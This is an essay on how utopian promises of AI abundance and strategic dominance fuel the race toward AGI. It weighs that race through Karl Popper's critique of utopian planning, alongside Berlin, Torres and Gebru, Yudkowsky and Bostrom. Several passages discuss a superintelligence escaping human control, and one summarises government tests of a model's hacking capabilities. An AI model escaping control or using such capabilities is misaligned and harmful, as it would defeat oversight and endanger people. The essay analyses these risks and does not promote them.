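# How promises of an AI utopia feed the race to build advanced AI

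## The promised prize and the race to reach it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build one or both. Many of their leaders, along with politicians and investors, expect the result to cure diseases, multiply wealth and give the country that builds it first lasting power over its rivals. Some conclude that nobody should slow the work, and others that their own side has to finish first. Critics who follow the philosopher Karl Popper reply that people can excuse almost any risk or coercion by promising a large enough good.

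Authors define AGI differently, which changes their forecasts. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) set the bar at the most competent humans, well above a merely capable one. Much of the dispute is about how quickly superintelligence would follow AGI. It could follow quickly through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research that produces better systems, which then do the next round of research even faster. Better systems could also help design chips and attract more investment, which would speed up the process further. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think that without a collective decision to slow down "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely".

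In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts by Katja Grace and colleagues, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Sceptics answer that new ideas must still go through procurement and production before they change anything, and that factories move more slowly than software.

Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer or state to move faster, and spend less on safety, because others may get there first. Suppose two companies each have a model that needs three more months of testing. Both might prefer that both of them test. But a company that tests while its competitor ships loses customers, and perhaps its place among the leading developers, and each knows the other faces the same choice. So both may ship early although neither wanted to. Governments deciding whether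 to regulate their own industry face a similar problem. This can happen even if nobody is reckless and the other side is not racing, as long as each side thinks the other might be.

### Abundance and advantage

The prize people expect from advanced AI has two parts. One is abundance, meaning benefits that many can share, such as a vaccine or cheap energy. The other is advantage, meaning power over rivals, which only some can hold. Speakers often conflate the two.

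The hopes for abundance are familiar enough. Rendall and colleagues add a political one: growth on this scale might ease tensions between countries, and scarcity might largely disappear as a reason for conflict. (They also point to Jens Jørund Tyssedal, who calls abundance a mirage and argues that AI cannot end scarcity at all.)

The extreme form of advantage sounds like science fiction to most people when they first hear of it. It is called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first developer of superintelligence would gain such an advantage, and reconstructs the reasoning behind it. In this reasoning, AI systems first take over AI research. Progress then depends on the quality of those systems, so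 the leader improves faster than the follower and even a small lead grows. The leader next turns its systems to military work. The paper's examples include missile defences good enough to undo mutual nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and very large drone swarms. With these capabilities, the leader can shut down every other AI programme, by threat or by force, and make its position permanent.

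Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who set out this view in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*, thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Others doubt particular steps in the argument. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and several analysts expect spies to make any lead short-lived. Amadori and colleagues point out that the whole argument also assumes that the people who build a superintelligence will be able to control it, and that if they can't, nobody wins the race.

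The two parts of the prize, abundance and advantage, give different reasons to hurry. Someone who wants abundance loses by every year of delay but has little reason to care who gets there first, provided the inventor sells or shares the result, since a cure discovered in Shanghai also works in Ohio. Someone who wants advantage, or fears a rival having it, cares much more about who finishes first than about when. If the United States and China both stopped for a year, under an agreement that each could verify, patients waiting for a cure would lose a year, but strategists would lose almost nothing because the gap between the two countries would stay about the same. For the same reason, a government that wants abundance has grounds to pool research with its rivals, while one that wants advantage has grounds to keep chips away from them. When Rendall and colleagues write that "at most one party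 could win" a race to superintelligence, their claim is true of advantage but not of abundance.

Abundance and decisive advantage are hard to separate in practice, since the same system would supply both, and a state with a decisive advantage would also decide who gets the abundance. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, hopes that democracies might turn their lead in AI into a "durable advantage". Aschenbrenner proposes that once the United States is clearly winning, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference, in return for rules against the spread of the technology. It may be a lot to ask a rival to trust such an offer from a state that could by then crush it.

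### The argument for speed, step by step

Stripped down, the argument that joins the prize to the race has three steps.

1. The prize is immense: advanced AI will bring abundance or advantage, and perhaps both, on a scale that no earlier technology has matched.
2. Delay forfeits part of the prize or hands it to a rival.
3. Therefore the risks and impositions of speed are acceptable.

The risks extend to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The impositions are burdens people never agreed to bear, from weaker safety rules at home to coercion of other countries.

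Few people say this so bluntly, but official language comes close. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

As it stands, the conclusion does not follow. Even an immense prize may not justify the risk taken to get it, so step 3 needs a comparison of the two. It also needs the assumption that hurrying does not destroy the chance of getting the prize, and a reason why the people who would bear the risk may not refuse it. Most of the disagreement is about these missing parts, though some is about the first two steps.

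Those who dispute step 1 mostly dispute its claim about advantage. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", a loose family of views on which AI takes over much human work and speeds up science and growth, but yields no weapon that lets one state prevail over all the others. On these views, coming second would be a commercial disappointment. Someone who holds them can still expect AI to bring enormous abundance.

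Step 2 combines two claims, which different critics dispute. The first is that delay would let a rival take the prize. Some critics reply that the rival may not be racing. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and some of these critics add that talk of a race could start one. The second claim is that delay would forfeit the prize. Advocates of waiting reply that most of the benefits would still be available after a slower and safer approach, and that countries could agree beforehand to share them. Of the two main camps in favour of speed, the one that argues from rivalry with China relies on the first claim, and the one that argues from abundance relies on the second. The verified joint pause imagined above would therefore address the concern about China but not the concern about losing the abundance.

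Popper's followers challenge the move to step 3. They can accept that the promised good is real and still object to using a picture of a perfect future to justify sacrifices in the present. Philosophers and economists who try to quantify this trade also address step 3, and their answers differ widely, depending partly on whether they count the lives of people who may never exist. Researchers who model races add that a larger prize may also increase the risk, because competitors who see more to win may take less care.

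A more drastic objection to step 3 comes from what Amadori and colleagues call the "extinction doctrine". Its holders largely agree with the dominance doctrine about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become, but they deny that anybody is on course to control it. If they are right, whoever wins the race gets neither abundance nor advantage, so there is no prize to weigh against the risk. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between these doctrines are blurred, and many experts give weight to more than one. Rendall and colleagues, for example, take seriously the danger that a rival wins, the danger that nobody does, and the danger that the race ends in a war.

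The argument also may not motivate anyone, whether or not it is sound. Companies might race for ordinary profit, and governments out of rivalry, with or without a promised utopia.

### The contest in December 2026

The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the race. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three leading labs with a changing group of dozens in China. How far behind the Chinese developers are depends on the measure. Using an index that combines many tests, the research group Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Those data seem to run to about the end of 2025. In the spring of 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests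 AI models, estimated that DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which briefly seemed to have closed the gap with American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, the part of programming that deals with what users see. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government institutes that covered only hacking, found K3 behind the strongest American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved turning a known flaw in browser software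 into a working attack, K3 never gained the power to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so on 20. K3 could still do harm, since it completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts.

The autumn's estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI differ. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, puts the performance gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months and cites American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. These claims conflict less than they appear to, because when all the leading models do well on a test, a gap of three points can reflect many months of work. An overall lag of four to nine months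 seems a fair estimate, with Chinese models closer than that in some kinds of coding and clearly behind in hacking.

In most industries, a competitor eight months behind is close. If Aschenbrenner is right that months are decisive, eight months is an enormous lead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now thinks the decisive period is very near. In its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

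Their main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues derive from this an acceleration due to AI of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of reaching such a figure by November, which is a reason both to take the new evidence seriously and to be wary of the models. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

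The experts in the 2023 survey forecast slower progress, with even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. That milestone is broader than AI research, and the survey is old for this field; Rendall and colleagues note that many people now expect AGI within a decade. The case for hurrying and the case for stopping both depend on whether the wait is closer to one year or twenty. Lifland and colleagues, who expect the shortest wait, draw the opposite conclusion from step 3. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe and China could probably steal the recipe for training it.

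## Popper's warning about politics aimed at a perfect future

Karl Popper, best known as a philosopher of science, wrote his main political books in the late 1930s and early 1940s while teaching in New Zealand. He called them his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. In them he traced totalitarianism partly to a mistaken idea of what it means to act rationally. His shortest account of the mistake is *Utopia and Violence*, an address he gave in Brussels in June 1947 and published the following year.

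### From rational action to violence

Popper attacks a view he calls Utopianism, which holds that reformers must decide what the best society would look like before they ask how to get there. The argument for it starts from a premise most people would accept, that an action is rational if it makes good use of the available means to reach some end. It follows that nobody can act rationally without an end in mind. In politics, this seems to imply that reformers must start with the ideal society, because smaller aims are only steps and reformers cannot judge a step without knowing where it should lead. The view therefore requires a utopian blueprint, a picture of the ideal society and of the path to it, which all political action must then serve.

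Popper thinks the trouble starts with the choice of the end. Physics can show people how to build a plough, an aeroplane or an atomic bomb, but not whether they ought to build one. Science can't determine which ideal society they ought to build either. Popper still sees a point in arguing about ends, and notes that he is doing so himself. He claims only that no scientific method can settle disagreements between people whose ideals differ, so some of those disagreements will resemble religious ones.

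Suppose that two groups hold different ideals, and that each believes rational politics cannot begin until everyone has fixed on one. They cannot compromise as they could over a tax rate, so each has to convert the other or crush it. Building the ideal society takes a long time, and the aim has to stay the same throughout, so the winners have a reason to stamp out competing ideals and even the memory of them. Their own supporters may also change their minds during the upheaval. If the aim changes halfway, the steps already taken may lead away from the new one, and the sacrifices will have been for nothing. To prevent that, the planners need propaganda, censorship and in the end the destruction of all opposition. Popper writes that they "become gods," because they hold this power and must also claim to have known best from the start.

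Popper's weakest claim is that people who cannot settle such a disagreement by argument will fight about it. In many cities, Catholics, Muslims and atheists live peacefully on the same street despite disagreeing about the purpose of life. Popper could reply that this works because none of them gets to arrange society around their answer, as a utopian wants to. This seems right, but it limits his warning to ideals that one group would impose on everybody.

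### Blueprints and piecemeal reform

Popper had made an earlier version of the argument in chapter 9 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), with more about practical failure and less about rival faiths. He argues there that rebuilding a whole society takes strong central rule by a few people. It also causes years of inconvenience, so the rulers learn to ignore complaints, including those that would have shown their measures were failing. The work outlasts them, and their successors may want a different society. Planning it would also require knowing how societies respond to sweeping changes, and nobody has enough experience of making such changes to know.

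Popper's alternative is piecemeal social engineering, in which reformers try to remove specific evils by changing one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the schools, and adjusting as they see the results. He writes of these reforms, "If they go wrong, the damage is not very great." He also expects people to agree more easily about evils than about ideals, since those who suffer can describe what is wrong.

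An engineer might object that factories are designed whole, on paper. Popper answers that engineers can do this only because they have already made their mistakes on earlier machines. Few manufacturers would put a new engine into production from a drawing, without first building a model and tinkering with it. (A programmer, leontrolski (2022), in *Karl Popper on rewrites*, has republished a 1940 lecture containing much the same passage, for the benefit of colleagues who like to tear down old software and start again.)

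Popper calls the extreme form of utopian planning canvas-cleaning, after a passage in which Plato's philosophers begin work on a city by deporting everyone over the age of ten. Popper objects to the cruelty, and also to the idea that planners can stand outside the society they propose to wipe out. Their standards of decency and their dreams of something better come from that society.

Popper still supports ambitious reform. He recommends fighting poverty "by direct means", such as guaranteeing everybody a minimum income, and fighting disease by building hospitals and medical schools. He sees no reason why an international court and police force should not work. He accepts that a piecemeal reformer may have a blueprint in mind and hope that mankind will one day reach an ideal state. He also makes a concession that is important for AI, allowing in a bracketed remark that "a fairly concrete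 and realizable end may justify temporary measures" that no distant ideal could excuse.

The line between piecemeal and utopian engineering is hard to draw in practice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when Popper wrote these books, he counted at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, probably in part because he still thought of the revolution as progressive. In chapter 9 he credits Lenin with a kind of piecemeal engineering in the 1920s, when money and markets returned after a disastrous attempt to rebuild society from scratch. By 1957 he was dedicating a book to the victims of fascist and communist belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny". Popper drew the distinction himself and still misclassified the Soviet Union, so other people may well make the same mistake about an AI company.

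### Popper's argument and Berlin's

Popper's argument about very large promises is easy to confuse with a different one by the philosopher and historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin.

Popper rejects any proposal that one generation should suffer so that later ones can be happy for good. He writes that such a proposal is "improved neither by a high degree of promised happiness" nor by the number of generations who would enjoy it. All generations are transient, so nobody can discount the present one as a mere transition, and all have an equal right to consideration. He also thinks people should never try to balance one person's misery against another's happiness. The reasoning behind the sacrifice could also be repeated without end. If people in the 2020s may suffer for the sake of people in the 2050s, then people in the 2050s may suffer for the sake of people in the 2080s, and so on until humanity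 dies out, as Popper assumes it eventually will.

In "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988), Berlin imagines people who are certain that human problems have a final solution, one that would make mankind just, happy and harmonious for ever. "What could be too high a price to pay for that?" he asks, and he names Lenin, Trotsky and Mao among those who held this faith. In a later address, which the blogger Schneiderman (2014) quotes, he wrote that such people "must believe that no price can be too high to pay". The Open University's *Two concepts of freedom* attributes to him the beliefs that the hope of reconciling all human goals has often led to atrocities and that nobody could reconcile them all even in principle.

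The psychologist Steven Pinker expresses Berlin's point as a calculation. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), he describes a "pernicious utilitarian calculus" in which everyone in a utopia is happy forever, so its value is infinite and a few million deaths seem justified to reach it. In a passage reprinted by Kling in *Steven Pinker on Utopian Ideologies*, he adds that, by the same reasoning, people who object are "the only thing standing in the way of an infinitely good world", which Pinker implies would make them immensely evil.

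The two arguments differ when the promised benefit is large but finite, as when a company promises to cure cancer by 2035. Pinker's calculation then sets a limit on what anyone should sacrifice for it, and a critic can check the numbers, whereas Popper's objection does not depend on them.

His point about generations, however, is weaker if the same people bear the burdens and receive the benefits, as when a patient takes a risky drug. Many AI developers promise results within a decade or so, in which case most people now alive would do both. Popper's rule against balancing one person's misery with another's happiness remains, but it is so strict that, read literally, it would stop a city from moving one unwilling family to make room for a park.

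Negative utilitarianism is the view that reducing suffering takes priority over increasing happiness. In a well-known objection to its extreme form, R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that if only suffering counts, a ruler who could kill everybody painlessly would have a duty to do so. Popper need not accept this, because he was proposing a guide for public policy, where people also have a right to arrange their own lives. But anyone who uses his ideas to discuss human extinction needs a further reason to think extinction is bad.

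### Torres and Gebru on the race to AGI

The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have made the best-known attempt to apply this kind of criticism to AI. In "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, they ask why so many people treat building AGI as an unquestioned goal. They attribute this to seven overlapping movements whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, people in these movements hope to enhance human beings through technology, expect AI to transform the world, want to spread through space, or try to work out how to do the most good, including for people in the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace the movements' values to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and argue that eugenicists' prejudices survive among those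 who want to build AGI. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, also has a web page called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which mocks chief executives who promise utopia "any day now" in return for seven trillion dollars.

Gebru and Torres also have an engineering objection, which would hold even if the eugenic ancestry were irrelevant. Engineers can test a system built for a specific job because they know what it should do and where people will use it, but nobody knows how to test a system that is supposed to do everything. So Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety procedures. This comes close to Popper's advice about institutions.

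Torres raised the moral objection in a 2023 Salon article, asking "what exactly is off the table" if the end is a world of infinite or astronomical value. The article quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects AI to help with everything from curing all diseases to interstellar travel, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who foresees "abundance at a scale that is difficult to imagine". Torres contrasts these promises with the lawsuits over companies' use of other people's work, and with the people in poorer countries who sorted through horrifying material for OpenAI's systems, some for $1.32 an hour.

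This is Berlin's argument more than Popper's, and it does not show that the promise of utopia made a difference. Clothing companies pay very low wages without any such promise. Torres would need evidence that OpenAI would have paid more, or that the public would have objected more strongly, if the company had promised only a better search engine. In the interview that makes up the rest of the article, the futurist Monika Bielskyte accepts that some believers are sincere, but suspects that for many tech billionaires the grand visions are a "smokescreen" for getting richer. An excuse that its users do not believe can still do damage, but it differs from the sincere fanaticism that worried Berlin, and ordinary scrutiny of companies might be enough to deal with it.

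Bielskyte and Torres also object that utopias leave people out. Bielskyte observes that disabled people appear in dystopian fiction but almost never in utopian fiction, because writers tend to imagine perfect worlds as free of disability. This is a problem for promises to cure everything. Popper also wanted to fight disease, but he would start from what sufferers complain of, and some disabled people do not regard their disability as something to cure.

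In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan describes the beliefs grouped under the label as loosely connected, and doubts that people can learn much about Silicon Valley from it. That doubt seems fair at least on the pace of AI development, since people within the seven movements disagree bitterly over whether to build AGI soon.

### Does the race fit Popper's description?

The utopians Popper describes pursue a fixed goal by a planned path, suppressing rival aims and sacrificing living people to reach it. The race to build advanced AI partly fits this description.

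The abundance that AI companies promise is more like a larger budget than a blueprint for an ideal society. Altman's hopes, which include cures, fusion power and space colonies, leave open who would own the power stations or govern the colonies. People could want all of it and still disagree about property, religion and family life. Some of the people who think hardest about a near-perfect future also deny that anyone knows how to reach it. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the future could fall far short of what humanity might have achieved even if people avoid obvious catastrophes, reach abundance and mostly get what they want for themselves. A single moral mistake that is easy to make and hard to notice might be enough. Popper would have liked this humility, but he might also have worried that the fewer futures count as near-perfect, the more tempted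 people would be to steer everyone towards one of them.

But AGI can become the fixed goal. Someone who expects it to solve climate change, poverty and ageing has a reason to put off direct work on all of them, and Popper warned in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that utopian methods easily become a means of "continually postponing action". A health ministry would be making this mistake if it closed its malaria programme because it expected AI to cure malaria soon, whereas using an AI system to design a malaria vaccine in a laboratory would be the kind of work Popper recommended.

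AI developers have even less of a planned path than a fixed end. They release a model, see what people do with it, fix what they can and train the next one. OpenAI calls this "iterative deployment", and it resembles piecemeal engineering in form. But Popper favoured small steps because they keep mistakes small and let people undo them. If the routine that produced harmless models also produces one that can escape human control, developers may be unable to correct the mistake. People who expect AI to improve gradually and stay correctable can therefore cite Popper in their support, but this is much harder for people who expect an intelligence explosion, whatever the release schedule.

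Claims that AGI is inevitable fit Popper's account better than any plan does. He used the term "historicism" for the belief that history has a necessary direction which scholars can discover. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought this belief was false because events depend partly on what people know, and nobody can know today what people will discover later. Strictly speaking, someone who believes a future is inevitable has no reason to work for it, and Popper found the alliance between historicists and utopian planners "somewhat strange". Yet Marx hoped to shorten the birth pangs of a society that he thought was coming anyway. Someone who says that AGI will arrive whatever anyone does, and that everyone must therefore build it faster, is in much the same position. Popper's objection doesn't apply to forecasters such as Lifland and colleagues, because they say what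 they expect if nobody deliberately slows the work down, and he accepted trends that depend on conditions.

The leading American and Chinese AI companies want to build much the same machine, so they are mostly not rival utopians. They compete for customers, or their governments compete for security, and none of them needs to erase the memory of a competing ideal. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage could put an end to every other idea of what AI is for. It would not need a blueprint beforehand, since it could draw one up afterwards.

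The sacrifice of living people is hardest to judge, because the worst harm in question might never happen. Popper had in mind planners who knowingly inflict misery. A developer who accepts some chance of catastrophe hopes that nobody will be harmed, and Popper left no method for deciding how large a chance a given prize could justify. In his bracketed remark about means and ends, he excused only temporary measures, taken for an end that people can actually reach. If superhuman AI is a year or two away, it could meet the second condition. Low pay or a burst of lax regulation might count as temporary, but human extinction or permanent rule by whoever finished first would not.

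Popper thought nobody knew enough to redesign a society. AI enthusiasts can answer that a superintelligence might know enough, an answer that was not available to Plato or Lenin. Alexander (2024), in *The Open Society as an Enemy*, finds a gap in Popper's reasoning that leaves room for this answer. Popper writes that planners "cannot possess such knowledge", but his only reason is that they have too little experience, which they might get by trying.

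Alexander still thinks Popper's conclusion was right, because Soviet planners tried, with enormous effort, and failed. Funeral directors had to produce the planned number of coffins even when fewer people died. Planners who measured success by the quantity of raw material used got chandeliers so heavy that they might tear out of the ceiling. A superintelligence with good local data could presumably have planned the right number of coffins. But it might not have fixed the chandeliers, because the planners had chosen a bad measure of success, and a cleverer system pursuing that measure would have made them even heavier. Greater intelligence also would not solve the problem Popper started from, that science cannot determine people's final ends.

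### Hope without a blueprint

Alexander's main objection is that Popper offers only two options, fixing problems one by one or rebuilding everything. Many problems are connected, so solving one makes another better or worse, and Alexander argues that a sensible reformer would work on connected problems together. Alexander calls this multifaceted social engineering and explains it with an analogy from evolutionary biology, in which every possible set of policies is a point on a hilly landscape and height represents how well society works. Reformers who only take small steps uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if there is a much higher one across the valley.

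This correction is fair, and it would allow a government to redesign its tax system, labour law and safety rules together in response to AI, which Popper's advice to change one institution at a time seems to discourage. It gives much less support to someone who wants to leap to an ideal society. Accepting a period in which things get worse makes sense only for people who have grounds for believing that something better will follow and who can survive the decline.

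Others defend utopian thinking. The historian Russell Jacoby, in *Picture Imperfect* (2005), distinguishes writers who plan the future in detail from those who long for a better world without describing it. He thinks liberal critics such as Popper and Berlin discredited both. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright looked for "real utopias", institutions that people can try out now, such as city budgets that residents draw up themselves. Another of his examples was an unconditional basic income, which is close to the minimum income that Popper recommended as an alternative to utopia. So the dispute is partly about what the word "utopia" means. The defenders' substantive argument is that people who never imagine a very different society will accept evils they could have removed. Popper has no good reply to this, but he hardly needs one, because he allowed piecemeal reformers to dream of a better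 society.

People who hope for a great deal from AI but want to stop building it pose a more serious problem, at least for Berlin's argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who as a young man wanted to bring about superintelligence about as fast as possible, called in *Time* magazine in March 2023 for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on training the largest models. He still hoped for a magnificent future, but had come to think that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Believing in a perfect future does not commit a person to accepting any sacrifice for it, because the sacrifice also has to bring that future about. If rushing to build AGI would probably destroy humanity, then the better the future AI could bring, the stronger the reason to wait.

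Torres has argued elsewhere that people who want to halt AI and people who want to accelerate it share a dream of utopia and disagree mainly about how likely disaster is. That is largely true of Yudkowsky. But whether people favor hurrying depends on how likely they think disaster is, so a critic cannot explain the haste by the shared dream alone.

### Whether fear can excuse as much as hope

Yudkowsky's article also raises the symmetry objection. If an infinite good could excuse any amount of coercion, so could the prevention of an infinite loss. Pinker's sum works equally well with a minus sign in front of it, and people who want to stop AI have made proposals at least as drastic as those of people who want to speed it up. In the article, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a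 nuclear exchange if that was what it took to prevent large training runs. (He was describing how states should enforce an international agreement, and has said that he does not support violence by individuals.)

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written hopefully about life after superintelligence, took the reasoning further in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one day somebody may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from ordinary materials. A government might then be able to prevent disaster only by watching nearly everyone nearly all the time. Bostrom imagines each person wearing a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones that transmit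 to monitoring stations. He does not recommend building such a system and discusses how a tyrant might use it, but he concludes that the possibility of a black ball changes the case for mass surveillance and much stronger global governance.

History gives the objection some support. Leader Maynard's *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022) covers campaigns of violence that have killed between 80 million and 200 million people since 1900. He names Popper and Berlin as early critics who associated such dangers with totalitarian ideologies, and he thinks scholars who treat utopian or revolutionary aims as central have mistaken the main cause. On his account, the people who organise mass killing mostly rely on familiar ideas about security. They portray civilians as threats and criminals, and insist there is no alternative. Guatemala's military rulers in the 1970s, for instance, responded to a guerrilla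 insurgency by massacring Maya communities. Organisers of mass killing also claim that the violence will bring tremendous future benefits, but he means strategic benefits.

No AI developer is doing anything remotely comparable, so Leader Maynard's account applies only loosely. Still, if he is right, the promise to cure all diseases is less likely to excuse coercion than the warning that a rival is about to dominate the world. Popper had lived through an example of what such fear can lead to. In his Brussels address, he feared that new weapons might destroy civilisation, perhaps within ten years, and recalled that the threat of Nazism had led the Allies to develop them. The Allies built the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build it first, not because they had a utopian blueprint.

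Popper's rules apply differently to hope and fear, but they don't settle the matter. His ban on setting one person's misery against another's happiness does not apply to someone who would coerce people to prevent extinction, because that person is comparing one evil with a worse one. Popper accepts such comparisons, and asks reformers to meet existing evils "without creating worse evils". But he trusts people to agree about evils because evils are "with us here and now" and the sufferers can speak for themselves. Nobody has suffered extinction by AI, and people know of it only through arguments, about which experts disagree enormously. In that respect it is closer to the distant ideals he distrusts.

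So it matters what kind of coercion people propose. A treaty that limited the few hundred largest data centres, sent in inspectors, and lapsed unless governments renewed it could count as piecemeal reform. That holds even if an international police force backed it, and Popper wanted institutions that could tell aggression from defence. Bostrom's freedom tags could not count as piecemeal reform, because people who came to find them intolerable could not organise against them unobserved. Yudkowsky's proposal is hard to classify, because he would forbid one narrow activity, as a piecemeal reformer might, but would let the enforcers risk a nuclear war to stop it.

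## The case for speed from abundance

The best argument for building advanced AI soon is about deaths happening now, and it does not require promising a perfect society. Popper wanted reformers to start with evils of that kind. Roughly 60 million people die each year, about 10 million of them from cancer. If advanced AI would one day prevent many of those deaths, then in every year without it, many people die whom it could have saved.

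In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, Andreessen argues that any slowing of AI will cost lives. In a passage that TechRadar reprints, he lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix, and he calls the deaths that would follow from holding AI back "a form of murder".

### The cost of waiting

The accusation is exaggerated, but the reasoning behind it is familiar from the regulation of medicines. If an agency approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and their families can sue. But people also die when an agency takes two years too long to approve a good drug, and nobody can tell which of them it would have saved. Officials are blamed for the first mistake and hardly ever for the second, so they tend to be too slow. Advocates of speed think a government considering a pause on AI is in the same position, because a pause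 is also a choice that has victims, even though it looks like doing nothing.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on what AI could do if all goes well, Amodei notes, for example, that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 in nine months. That was very fast by usual standards, but he thinks it should have taken about two months. Thousands of people were dying every day for most of that wait.

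Delaying AI could lead to many deaths, even by the estimates of someone who distrusts the hype. Suppose AI would lead to a cure for most cancers in 2036 without a pause, and in 2037 with a one-year pause. At today's rates, nearly 10 million people would die of cancer in that extra year, most of whom would have lived longer with the cure. A sceptic who thinks AI has only a one in ten chance of producing such a cure should still expect the pause to result in several hundred thousand earlier deaths.

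The argument is serious, but it includes only the lives AI might save. In a response to the manifesto, Fortune (2023) asked about the lives AI might end, and whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow down AI in medicine. In 2026, Nick Bostrom tried to calculate how the lives saved compare with the lives risked.

A pause may also do less harm than the sum implies. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year without advanced AI, so some of the people in the example would survive anyway. And a year's pause would delay the cure by less than a year if people used the time to prepare. Hospitals could expand their capacity for clinical trials, and biologists could collect data that a later AI system would need.

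The charge of murder is also too broad, because it would cover AI companies, which put off cures themselves. In September 2025 Altman wrote that ten gigawatts of computing power might be enough for AI to cure cancer, or to tutor every student on earth. Nobody would want to choose between the two, he wrote, "so let's go build." A week later OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing videos, which also uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI could reply that popular products pay for research, though Altman admitted a few days after the launch that the company still had to find a way to make money from the videos. Hardly anyone would say that OpenAI killed cancer patients by launching a video app. People usually treat delay as a harm to be weighed against other considerations.

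### What the optimists promise, and by when

Andreessen makes the broadest promise. He calls technology "the engine of perpetual material creation, growth, and abundance" (Axios, *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says*, 2023). He also says today's medicine is in the "stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together (Axios, *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023).

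In his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", Altman wrote that superintelligence could arrive in "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). Two to three thousand days from then would be between early 2030 and late 2032. He also expected each person eventually to have a team of virtual experts (TechRadar, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares we could have superintelligence*).

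Altman's next long forecast, "The Gentle Singularity" of June 2025, is more specific. He expected systems that could produce novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027. People would still love their families and swim in lakes, but in the 2030s intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant", and by 2035 people might be starting to colonise space. He warned that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but thought the world would grow rich fast enough to consider policies it could never afford before.

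Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published his version in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026. He expects people to be using superintelligence within a few years. Each person would have an AI agent working for them day and night and a tutor with a doctorate in every subject. He and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had set out to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases by the end of the century, and he now expects this to happen much sooner. Unlike Altman, he predicts more jobs over time.

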